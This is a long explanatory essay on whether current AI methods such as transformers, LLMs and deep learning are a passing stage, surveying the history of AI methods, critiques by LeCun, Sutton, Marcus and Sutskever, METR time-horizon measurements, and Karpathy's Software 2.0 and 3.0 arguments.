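# Whether AI is a passing stage in software or a lasting change, and how well people have predicted how long its methods last

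## What it would mean for AI to be a passing stage

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a sentence, recognizing a face or writing a program. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s and have changed their minds more than once about how to build it. The leading systems of 2026 use deep learning, a method of learning from data. Some researchers expect another method to displace deep learning fairly soon, much as deep learning displaced earlier methods. Others think software that learns will remain in use, whatever happens to deep learning.

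The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "AI" covers several things of very different ages, and one could change without the others. For example, engineers could drop a network design from 2017 while people kept using chatbots, and the mathematics would stay the same even if investors halved their spending on AI.

### Software that people write and software that learns

Most software consists of instructions that a person wrote. To make a program that reads handwritten digits on bank checks, for example, a programmer studies the digits and writes rules, such as that a closed loop above a straight stroke is a 9 and two stacked loops are an 8. The rule for 9 fails when someone leaves the loop open, so the programmer adds an exception, and then another for the next failure. For decades most AI worked this way too. This approach is called symbolic AI because it uses rules and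 logic that people write in symbols. It includes the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied rules drawn from human specialists.

A program that learns starts from examples instead:

1. The developers collect many images of digits and label each with the right answer.
2. They set up a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Connections join the neurons, and each connection has a number, its weight.
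3. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, commonly replacing a negative total with zero. In symbols, its output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are inputs, the w's are weights and b is one more adjustable number. The last layer produces a score for each of the ten digits.
4. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. A training program measures the error, works backward through the layers to find which way each weight should move to reduce it (a procedure called backpropagation), and moves every weight slightly.
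5. The program repeats this over the examples until the outputs fit the data. The developers then test the network on images that were not in the training set.

Whatever a neural network has learned about the digit 9 is spread across its weights, and no programmer writes a rule for it. The first layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

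Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, named the two kinds of program in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*. Software 1.0 is code that people write. In Software 2.0, people choose the data and a rough design for the network, and an automatic search finds the weights. When a network fails on a rare case, its developers add labeled examples of that case instead of editing code. Karpathy acknowledged that in many applications people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

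Learned and ordinary software are not fully separate. People still write the training program and most of the code around the finished network. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. So even if learned software lasts forever, it will probably have a good deal of ordinary software around it.

### Deep learning, the transformer and the LLM

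Deep learning is the training of neural networks that have many layers. The idea of a trainable network is old. Frank Rosenblatt designed the Perceptron in the late 1950s. It had a single layer of 512 adjustable weights, according to *Between the Booms*, a history column by Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*. AlexNet, a deep network, had about 60 million weights. It won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned much of the field toward deep learning.

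A transformer is one architecture, or design, for a deep network. An architecture specifies which units connect to which and in what order they compute. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a way to translate text. A transformer's central step, attention, compares each piece of the input with the others. Most of the strongest general-purpose models now use the transformer architecture.

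A large language model (LLM) is a model that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers first train a large network to do this on an enormous collection of writing, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

Nearly every LLM so far has been a transformer or a close relative, and every transformer is a deep network. But developers also use transformers for images and speech, and language models, which predict words, existed long before transformers, the design that now does this best. An essay from the University of Edinburgh traces language models to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1948, then to the speech recognition and translation programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and then to a 2007 component of Google Translate that was already on the scale of today's LLMs.

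### Four things that could end

The architecture is the narrowest part of AI that could prove temporary. The transformer era will have ended when the developers of leading systems no longer build on transformers, whatever they use instead.

LLMs would be a passing stage if the best systems were no longer built on models trained to predict text. Those systems might instead be built on a world model, which learns how an environment changes and is used to predict the effects of actions. They could still use the transformer architecture.

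Deep learning, which means training many-layered networks on data, is broader than either the transformer or today's LLMs. For it to end, the best systems would have to come from some other method. That would be a far bigger change than a new architecture, since both depend on deep learning.

The wave is a period of high investment in AI, high use and high public attention, whatever the method behind it. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of users of general-purpose AI at almost a billion and company investment at hundreds of billions of dollars. Investment could collapse while most of these people kept using AI, though it would improve more slowly and might cost more.

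The end of one level is more likely to end the levels below it than those above it. Abandoning deep learning would mean abandoning the transformer too, but deep learning could continue without the transformer. The wave depends only loosely on the other levels. Funding can fall while a method keeps working, and a new method can arrive during a boom and prolong it.

Critics of current AI differ over which methods they think will fall short. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, draws this distinction between two of the best-known critics. Both doubt that LLMs will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks deep learning may still lead to it in another form. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning and something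 else. On this reading, neither predicts that neural networks will disappear, though both views could be reported under the headline "AI is a dead end".

### How one level can end while the others continue

Google Translate has run since 2006, and its engineers have rebuilt its translation software several times. The first version used phrase-based statistical translation, which split a sentence into words and short phrases and translated them largely separately. Le and Schuster (2016) announced its replacement in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. The new system used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. The new system cut translation errors by 55% to 85% on several major language pairs.

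Recurrent networks looked secure at that point. Vaswani and colleagues described them as "firmly established" in work on text, but dropped recurrence altogether because it was slow. Each step of a recurrent network needs the result of the step before, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once has to wait. A transformer processes all the words of a training sentence together. On a standard English-to-German test it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human reference translations. That was more than 2 points above the best earlier result, and training took three and a half days on eight chips. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) recounts that recurrent networks had actually just lost their lead to another design, the convolutional network, before the transformer beat both.

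Deep learning continued when the transformer displaced recurrent networks. The transformer was still a many-layered network with weights that a training program adjusted to fit data. Researchers had already been adding attention to recurrent networks before the transformer used it. Chen and colleagues point out that the training techniques introduced with each new design also work, in principle, with the other designs.

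Google Translate also moved away from its old architecture gradually. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) described a hybrid in which a transformer processed the original sentence and a recurrent network generated the translation, because the recurrent network was much faster at that job and not significantly worse. In December 2025, Google began to add Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, to the service (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*).

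Over those two decades, the approach to learning changed, then the architecture, and then the kind of model, as a general LLM took over work from a network built only to translate. Throughout, people typed in sentences and got translations back, and every version, including the one from 2006, learned from data.

### Replaced, absorbed or abandoned

Recurrent networks were replaced by something that did the same job better, which is what most people have in mind when they call a technology a passing stage. This can happen to a whole approach as well as to an architecture. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two top machine learning conferences in the decade before 2013. After AlexNet, deep learning displaced the older statistical methods at the leading conferences, and the researchers who had done well under the old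 methods were slower to switch and lost influence.

A method can also be absorbed into ordinary software and carry on under another name. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that in the 1980s people used "expert system" for almost anything that automated a complex process with encoded rules. When the market for expert systems collapsed, the label became a liability. In the 1990s the same basic idea came back as "business logic", and rule-based automation became central to network security. A count of products sold as AI would therefore show the method disappearing even though programs still used it.

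Use of the label "AI" changes over time, which makes this kind of ending easy to misread. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how neural network researchers spent years establishing other names for their work, such as deep learning, and then returned to the old name in the 2020s. If the term fell out of fashion again, we could not conclude anything from that alone about the architecture, the kind of model or the approach to learning.

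People can also abandon a method, either by giving it up without having anything better for the job or by giving up on the job itself. Neural networks show that an abandoned method can return. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a single-layer network could recognize, and by the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks. A few researchers, many of them outside computer science departments, kept working on them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how backpropagation could train networks with more layers, and neural networks eventually took over the field. An abandoned method may only need more data and faster chips, but that is hard to tell at the time.

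### The leading methods since the 1950s

The dates below are approximate, and the periods overlap. Most of the dates are based on Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM and the list in Astral Codex Ten.

| Period | Leading method | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s to 1960s | Single-layer neural networks | The Perceptron learns to recognize simple images |
| 1960s to 1980s | Symbolic AI | Hand-written rules, logic and search |
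| 1980s | Expert systems | Symbolic programs sold to businesses |
| Late 1980s to about 2012 | Statistical methods | Probability models for speech, text and reasoning |
| 2012 onward | Deep learning | AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest |
| About 2014 to 2017 | Recurrent networks, for text | Deep networks that read word by word |
| 2017 onward | Transformer | Deep networks built on attention |
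| 2022 onward | LLM chatbots | ChatGPT brings LLMs to the general public |
| 2024 onward | Reasoning models | LLMs that work through intermediate steps before answering |
| 2025 to 2026 | AI agents | LLMs that use tools to carry out longer tasks |

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about history. Some earlier changes in how people make software lasted for decades and others faded, and the two sides disagree about why the lasting ones lasted. They also disagree about whether the AI winters, long falls in funding and interest that followed earlier booms, happened because the methods had failed or because funding had outgrown what the methods could do. People can measure how long leading AI methods have held their place, but the answer depends on how broadly they define a method. A more immediate question for the transformer, which is nine years old in 2026, is whether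 a successor is already displacing it.

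## The case that current methods will soon be replaced

The best-known arguments that today's methods will be replaced come from Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus and Ilya Sutskever. All four have studied learning, in machines or in people, for more than twenty years. They disagree about what is wrong with these methods and what should come next. Of the four, only LeCun predicted that LLMs would be replaced soon.

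### LeCun's deadline

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the "shelf life" of LLMs was "fairly short, probably three to five years", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes him as adding that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". By his estimate, their shelf life would end between January 2028 and January 2030.

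The last few words of that quotation make the claim much easier to satisfy. If the best systems in 2030 use a world model to plan and an LLM to put the plan into English, LeCun will have been right even though LLMs are still everywhere. Later in the same session, though, he said flatly that LLMs wouldn't be with us in five years, which looks much less likely for products with almost a billion users. He also said the timing depended on his own team's plan succeeding on schedule. The three to five years was therefore partly a research group's estimate of when it would finish its own project, and such estimates tend to be optimistic.

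LeCun spoke of a new paradigm for "AI architectures", but he argues against one kind of model. The systems he wants are still deep networks, and the versions his colleagues built at Meta use transformers.

### Four missing abilities

LeCun argued at Davos that intelligent behavior requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and complex planning, and that LLMs were capable of none of these.

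LeCun spent most of his time on the physical world. Text consists of pieces from a fixed list, so a model can assign a probability to every piece that might come next. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and he called predicting video "completely intractable" with the methods behind LLMs. He thinks this is why AI can pass the bar exam but no robot can do what a cat does.

LeCun used a calculation to argue that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. A typical LLM trains on up to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, of about three bytes each, which comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. Multiplying 16,000 hours by 3,600 seconds by 2 million bytes also gives about 10¹⁴ bytes, so a small child has taken in about as much data as the largest chatbot.

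The two totals don't measure quite the same thing, because most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, while a page of text is a person's summary of what was worth noticing. The conclusion also rules out less than it seems to, because many leading models now train on images, sound and video as well as text. But the comparison shows how much data about the physical world is available to anyone who finds a good way to learn from it.

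LeCun's criticism of LLMs' memory still holds. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after its developers release it, and the model works from those weights and the text it is given. It keeps nothing from a conversation unless other software saves notes and inserts them into the next one. Many products now do this, but LeCun had already dismissed such additions at Davos as attempts to "bolt some warts on".

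His list has proved least accurate on reasoning and planning. He said in the same session that nobody knew how to build AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks through many steps on their own. By 2026, companies were selling LLM agents that programmed for hours at a stretch.

### Predicting in the abstract

As a replacement, LeCun proposes a world model that ignores detail. He described the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and called it a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that a network computes to stand for an input.

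Imagine a video of a car driving down a road lined with trees. Where the car will be in a second is fairly predictable. How each leaf will move is not, and a network that has to predict every pixel will spend much of its effort on leaves or produce a blur that averages the possibilities. JEPA avoids the problem by predicting a representation of what comes next, from which the leaves can drop out. Training goes like this:

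1. The training program takes a video clip, x and y together, and hides one part of it, y.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part, x, into a representation, s(x).
3. A second encoder turns the hidden part into another representation, s(y).
4. A third network, the predictor, takes s(x), along with the position of the hidden part, and outputs a prediction of s(y).
5. The training program measures the distance between the prediction and s(y), and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to shrink it. No network ever has to redraw the hidden frames.

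If both encoders output all zeros for every clip, the prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Meta's versions prevent it by leaving the second encoder out of the training in step 5 and instead setting its weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights. Other versions add a penalty when the representations of different clips are too similar.

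To turn this into a planner, the developers give the predictor an action, such as "move the arm left", and train it to predict the state that follows. The planner tries many sequences of actions inside the model and scores each by how close its predicted result comes to the goal. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks again, and repeats the process. LeCun calls such systems objective-driven. He argues that developers could write safety limits into the scoring, where a clever prompt couldn't override them.

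The most substantial test so far came in June 2025, when Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta published *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data. Given a picture of the goal, the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is a good result for so little robot data, but it is far short of what a cat can do, and even further from the range of work that LLMs do.

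Predicting video, which LeCun called intractable, has worked better than he suggested. In August 2025 Google DeepMind showed Genie 3, which generates video at 24 frames a second of an environment that a user can move around in, and keeps the environment consistent for a few minutes. This makes it hard to say that predicting video can't work, but it doesn't settle which approach is better for controlling a robot, because a generated world can look right and still get the physics wrong.

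### AMI Labs and the statements of 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first round, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Tech Times also covered preprints that researchers close to LeCun released in late May 2026. The preprints supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models remain brittle.

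LeCun has kept to his position in public. At Davos in January 2026, he said that LLMs had succeeded "because language is easy" and called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" (Fortune, 2026). In Paris in July, he granted that LLMs were useful and handled sequences of symbols well, but said they would not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul in October, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the Seoul remarks, citing The Korea Herald.

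In the Seoul talk, LeCun also said that LLMs do very well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. This partly concedes a point he made in January 2025, when he listed reasoning and planning among the things LLMs couldn't do, since it is hard to write a long program or prove a theorem without some of both. That mainly leaves his claim about the physical world, which the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports best. Driverless taxis run in several cities, but only within set areas and after far more driving than a teenager needs to learn.

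### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun has another argument, which he has shown on slides since 2023, and this one would apply to text as much as to robots. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before. Suppose each token, or for simplicity each word, has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere from which it can't recover, and that these chances are independent. The first word is fine with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of n words with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer:

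| Chance of a fatal error per word | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. This is again an argument about the kind of model, and strictly it applies only to LLMs that produce text piece by piece, not to any that might produce it another way.

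The arithmetic is right, so any reply has to challenge the assumptions, one of which is that errors are independent. But most words in an answer are nearly certain given the others, and most of the risk comes from a few decisions, such as which method to use for a proof. If only ten words in 1,000 carry a 1% risk of error, the answer is right about 90% of the time.

The other assumption is that a model can't recover from a mistake, and the reply to this one is stronger. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step, but then gets back on track with probability 0.1 per step, because it rereads its work or runs a test that fails. In the long run it is on track 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, and that share doesn't depend on the length of the task. Reasoning models do backtrack in their written work, and coding agents run their programs, read the error messages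 and try again.

### How long a task models can finish

Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, can be used to test this. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

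In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. An agent produces far more than 1,000 words on a task of that size, so it would essentially never succeed if each word carried an independent 1% risk of a fatal error.

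The formula works better when applied to time instead of words. In his 2025 essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord noted that METR's early results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. On that assumption, a model with a 50% horizon T finishes a task of length t with probability 2 to the power −t/T. So success did fall roughly exponentially with task length, as LeCun predicted, but he was wrong to treat the rate as a fixed property of LLMs. As the horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours, the implied risk per minute fell 27-fold, though the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. Developers achieved this without the redesign he thought necessary.

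The argument still holds for work in which an agent has to be right nearly always. By the same formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Anyone who needs that reliability still has to give the agent short jobs or check its work.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours when Cotra (2026) discussed it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval was that wide because METR's earlier set contained few tasks that long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%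 in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of METR's chart look a bit too impressive, but not the recent part.

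The more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, against 26.7 hours from the chart. Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since the 26.7 hours is an estimate from a general index of AI capability, and METR's measured figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. But even with the 9 hours that Ord's formula gives, the gap with OpenAI is more than fortyfold. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the staff's requests may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures.

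I take these results together as fairly decisive against the claim that long outputs defeat LLMs in principle.

 Reliability on untidy work is a different matter, and there LeCun's worry about accumulating errors still describes what users run into.

### Sutton and learning after release

Richard Sutton shared the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" made him popular with people who build large models, so many of them were surprised when he called LLMs a dead end in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

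Sutton objects that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns to predict what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts if the result is a surprise. An LLM's weights don't change while it is in use, even if it gives a million people a wrong answer. Sutton also argues that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal nothing determines which action was right.

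Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, set out the alternative in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Future agents would learn over years from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations. Their rewards would come from the environment, such as a heart rate or an exam result, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer. The essay is a criticism both of LLMs as a kind of model and of the practice of training a network once and then freezing it. Sutton does not object to neural networks or to learning from data in general.

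One reason not to just leave the training program running after release is that ordinary deep networks get worse at learning as training continues. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave networks a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. In one version, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear network. Many of the units had stopped responding usefully. The researchers kept the networks able to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights, though they tested this on networks far smaller than an LLM.

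Developments in 2025 and 2026 have answered about half of Sutton's objection. Developers now train LLMs by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the models have goals and learn from results, at least before release. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this training works best. These gains came from experience, which could be read as support for Sutton, but the experience was useful because the models had already been trained on human text. Silver and Sutton's own example, the mathematics system AlphaProof, also started from about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million more by practice.

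Andrej Karpathy gave a related reply in October 2025, pointing out that a newborn zebra can run within an hour, so it can't have learned to run from its own experience. He argued that this ability comes mostly from evolution, and that training on text may be a crude substitute for evolution.

The other half of the objection is still correct. A new employee gets better at the job over six months, but a released LLM mostly doesn't, except through saved notes or when its developer brings out a new version. New versions now come every few months, so this limitation matters less than it once did for general skills, but they don't help much with what a particular company or customer needs.

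### Marcus and the return of symbols

Gary Marcus's objection is the most fundamental of the four because he argues that deep learning is not enough by itself. He wants to keep neural networks but combine them with symbolic methods. He laid out this program in *The Next Decade in AI* in 2020, but the core of his argument dates from the 1990s.

A basic neural network can learn to copy its training examples perfectly, giving 0110 for 0110, without learning the rule that the output equals the input. If it is trained only on even binary numbers, every example ends in 0. Given 0111, the network then answers 0110, whereas a person would see the rule and answer 0111. The network fails because backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last input was always 0 during training, so the weights attached to it never changed.

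Transformers don't fail in quite this way, since they apply the same weights at every position in a text. Marcus claims that networks of any scale still have the general weakness, performing well near their training data and unpredictably away from it. A symbolic program doesn't have this problem, because a rule for adding two numbers works even on numbers nobody has added before.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, supported Marcus's argument. The researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models could solve small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones,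 even when the prompt included the solution procedure.

Critics pointed out that some of the larger puzzles required more text than the models could output, and that some instances of another puzzle had no solution. More importantly, an LLM with access to a programming tool can write a ten-line program that solves the tower for any number of disks. Marcus readily accepts this, and argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025) that an LLM that calls a code interpreter is already a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic system.

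AlphaProof is one example that supports Marcus's view, because it used a network to propose steps and a formal proof checker to verify them. But in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language, with no proof checker. Their networks did the reasoning that Marcus thought would need explicit symbolic machinery.

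If every LLM that runs code counts as a win for Marcus, his forecast has come true without anyone having to replace current methods. The LLM decides when to write a program and what the program should do, and an ordinary computer executes it. This is quite different from the systems with built-in knowledge and explicit models of the world that he called for in 2020. His stronger claim, that deep learning alone will hit a wall, has looked less likely over the past two years. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus disputed the alarm that METR's chart caused. His best remaining evidence is probably the gap between performance on tidy benchmarks and on messy work, although it doesn't show that symbolic methods would close that gap.

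### Sutskever and the end of easy scaling

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining "as we know it" would end. Pretraining is the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text. Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. People noticed the prediction because Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had done as much as anyone to show that bigger networks work better.

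He developed the point in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said AI advanced through research ideas from 2012 to 2020, then through scaling from 2020 to 2025, because companies had a method that reliably turned more data and computing into better models. He argued that the field was now returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers.

Improving language models has always taken a lot of computing. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, from 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as computing to the power −0.05. Ten times the computing therefore leaves 10^−0.05, or 89%, of the error. Each further cut of 11% takes ten times as much computing as the one before, and it also needs more text, which is in limited supply.

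Sutskever's deeper worry is that models generalize much worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most of us would expect the second to have the better career. He said today's models are like the first student but more extreme, which would explain why they do well on tests and then make silly mistakes at work. He expected the present approach to keep improving for some time and then level off.

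Sutskever questions the training recipe behind today's LLMs, so his argument is about this kind of model. He doesn't expect deep learning to end. But his argument could matter for the current AI wave, because companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that more computing will produce better AI.

There is no sign yet of the leveling off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,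 so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup came from new ideas and how much from more computing.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a research advance, and it arrived just as returns from pretraining were becoming harder to get. If AI systems are now helping to find more such advances, Sutskever was right that progress would depend on research again, but wrong to expect a slowdown while people looked for the ideas.

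His complaint about generalization has held up better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models asked to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers produced none that the staff considered useful, and that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the real work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

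## The case that AI will last, with or without its present methods

LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Sutskever all expect future AI systems to learn from data, even if they work very differently from today's LLMs. So AI could last even if all four are right. People who expect it to last tend to give one of three reasons. Andrej Karpathy thinks learned software does many jobs better than any code a person could write. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks AI companies would quickly find a new method if the present one stopped improving. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI is a technology like electricity, which takes decades to spread but doesn't go away.

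### Software 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy compared training a network to compiling a program, which turns human-readable source code into instructions a chip can run. The training data corresponds to the source code, so a team that wants a better program spends most of its time collecting and cleaning data.

In June 2025 he added Software 3.0, in a keynote for startup founders. His notes for the talk, in Y Combinator's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), describe LLMs as a new kind of computer that people program in English. The prompt, meaning the text that a user gives the model, takes the place of the code. *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules Again* (2025) illustrates the scheme with sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a piece of writing is positive or negative. For product reviews, it might go like this:

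- In Software 1.0, a programmer writes rules in a language such as Python, perhaps counting words like "great" and "awful".
- In Software 2.0, a developer collects thousands of labeled reviews and trains a network on them.
- In Software 3.0, someone asks an LLM in plain English whether the customer liked the product.

Karpathy said in an online discussion of the talk that he meant the numbers as categories that can coexist, although they look like successive versions of one product, as the data science manager Marton Trencseni reported in *Karpathy* (2025). Software 3.0 also depends on 2.0, since an LLM is a trained network. The new part is that a person can give an LLM a new task without retraining it.

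Karpathy's main example of replacement comes from Tesla, where he led AI work for five years. Early versions of Autopilot, the company's driving system, used networks to find cars and lane lines in camera images. C++ code did most of the rest, such as combining the views from several cameras. Networks gradually took over that work too, and Tesla could delete large parts of the C++, according to *Talk*, a written summary of the keynote. The replacement continued after Karpathy left, and in early 2024 Tesla reported in its release notes that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ for driving on city streets.

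Driving suits learned code because nobody can write down what a cyclist looks like from every angle, but Tesla can collect any number of videos of cyclists. In 2017, Karpathy expected learned code to win wherever the right program isn't obvious but a computer can repeatedly check how well a candidate program does. His examples included speech recognition, speech synthesis and the game of Go, and neural networks have kept their lead in all three. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a 2026 talk, he thinks AI can eventually automate everything, in an order that depends mainly on how easily people can verify the results.

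Networks also have some practical advantages. A typical network does the same number of calculations on every input, so it can't get stuck in a loop and its running time is predictable. A team that needs a network to run twice as fast can remove half the units in each layer and retrain it, with some loss of quality, while doubling the speed of a large C++ program is usually hard. Running time is less predictable now than in 2017, because a reasoning model may write for a few seconds or for many minutes before it answers.

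### The bitter lesson

Karpathy's rule explains why networks beat hand-written code at particular tasks. Sutton, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argued that something similar had happened throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers built what they knew about a problem into their programs, which helped at first. Then the programs stopped improving, and more general methods that used far more computing eventually beat them. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the losing researchers had often spent years on their approach and preferred it.

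His explanation is mostly that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to plan a project as if the amount available were fixed. With a fixed amount, the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. Suppose the added knowledge makes a program as good as a simpler one with ten times the computing, and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. The simpler program then reaches the same level on the original budget in about six and a half years. It keeps improving after that, while the program with the added knowledge may have no good way to use the extra computing.

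Computer chess is Sutton's first example. Most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and many were dismayed in 1997 when a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves. They dismissed its method as brute force. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later beat those statistical methods with even more computing and less human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for hand-designed features such as edges.

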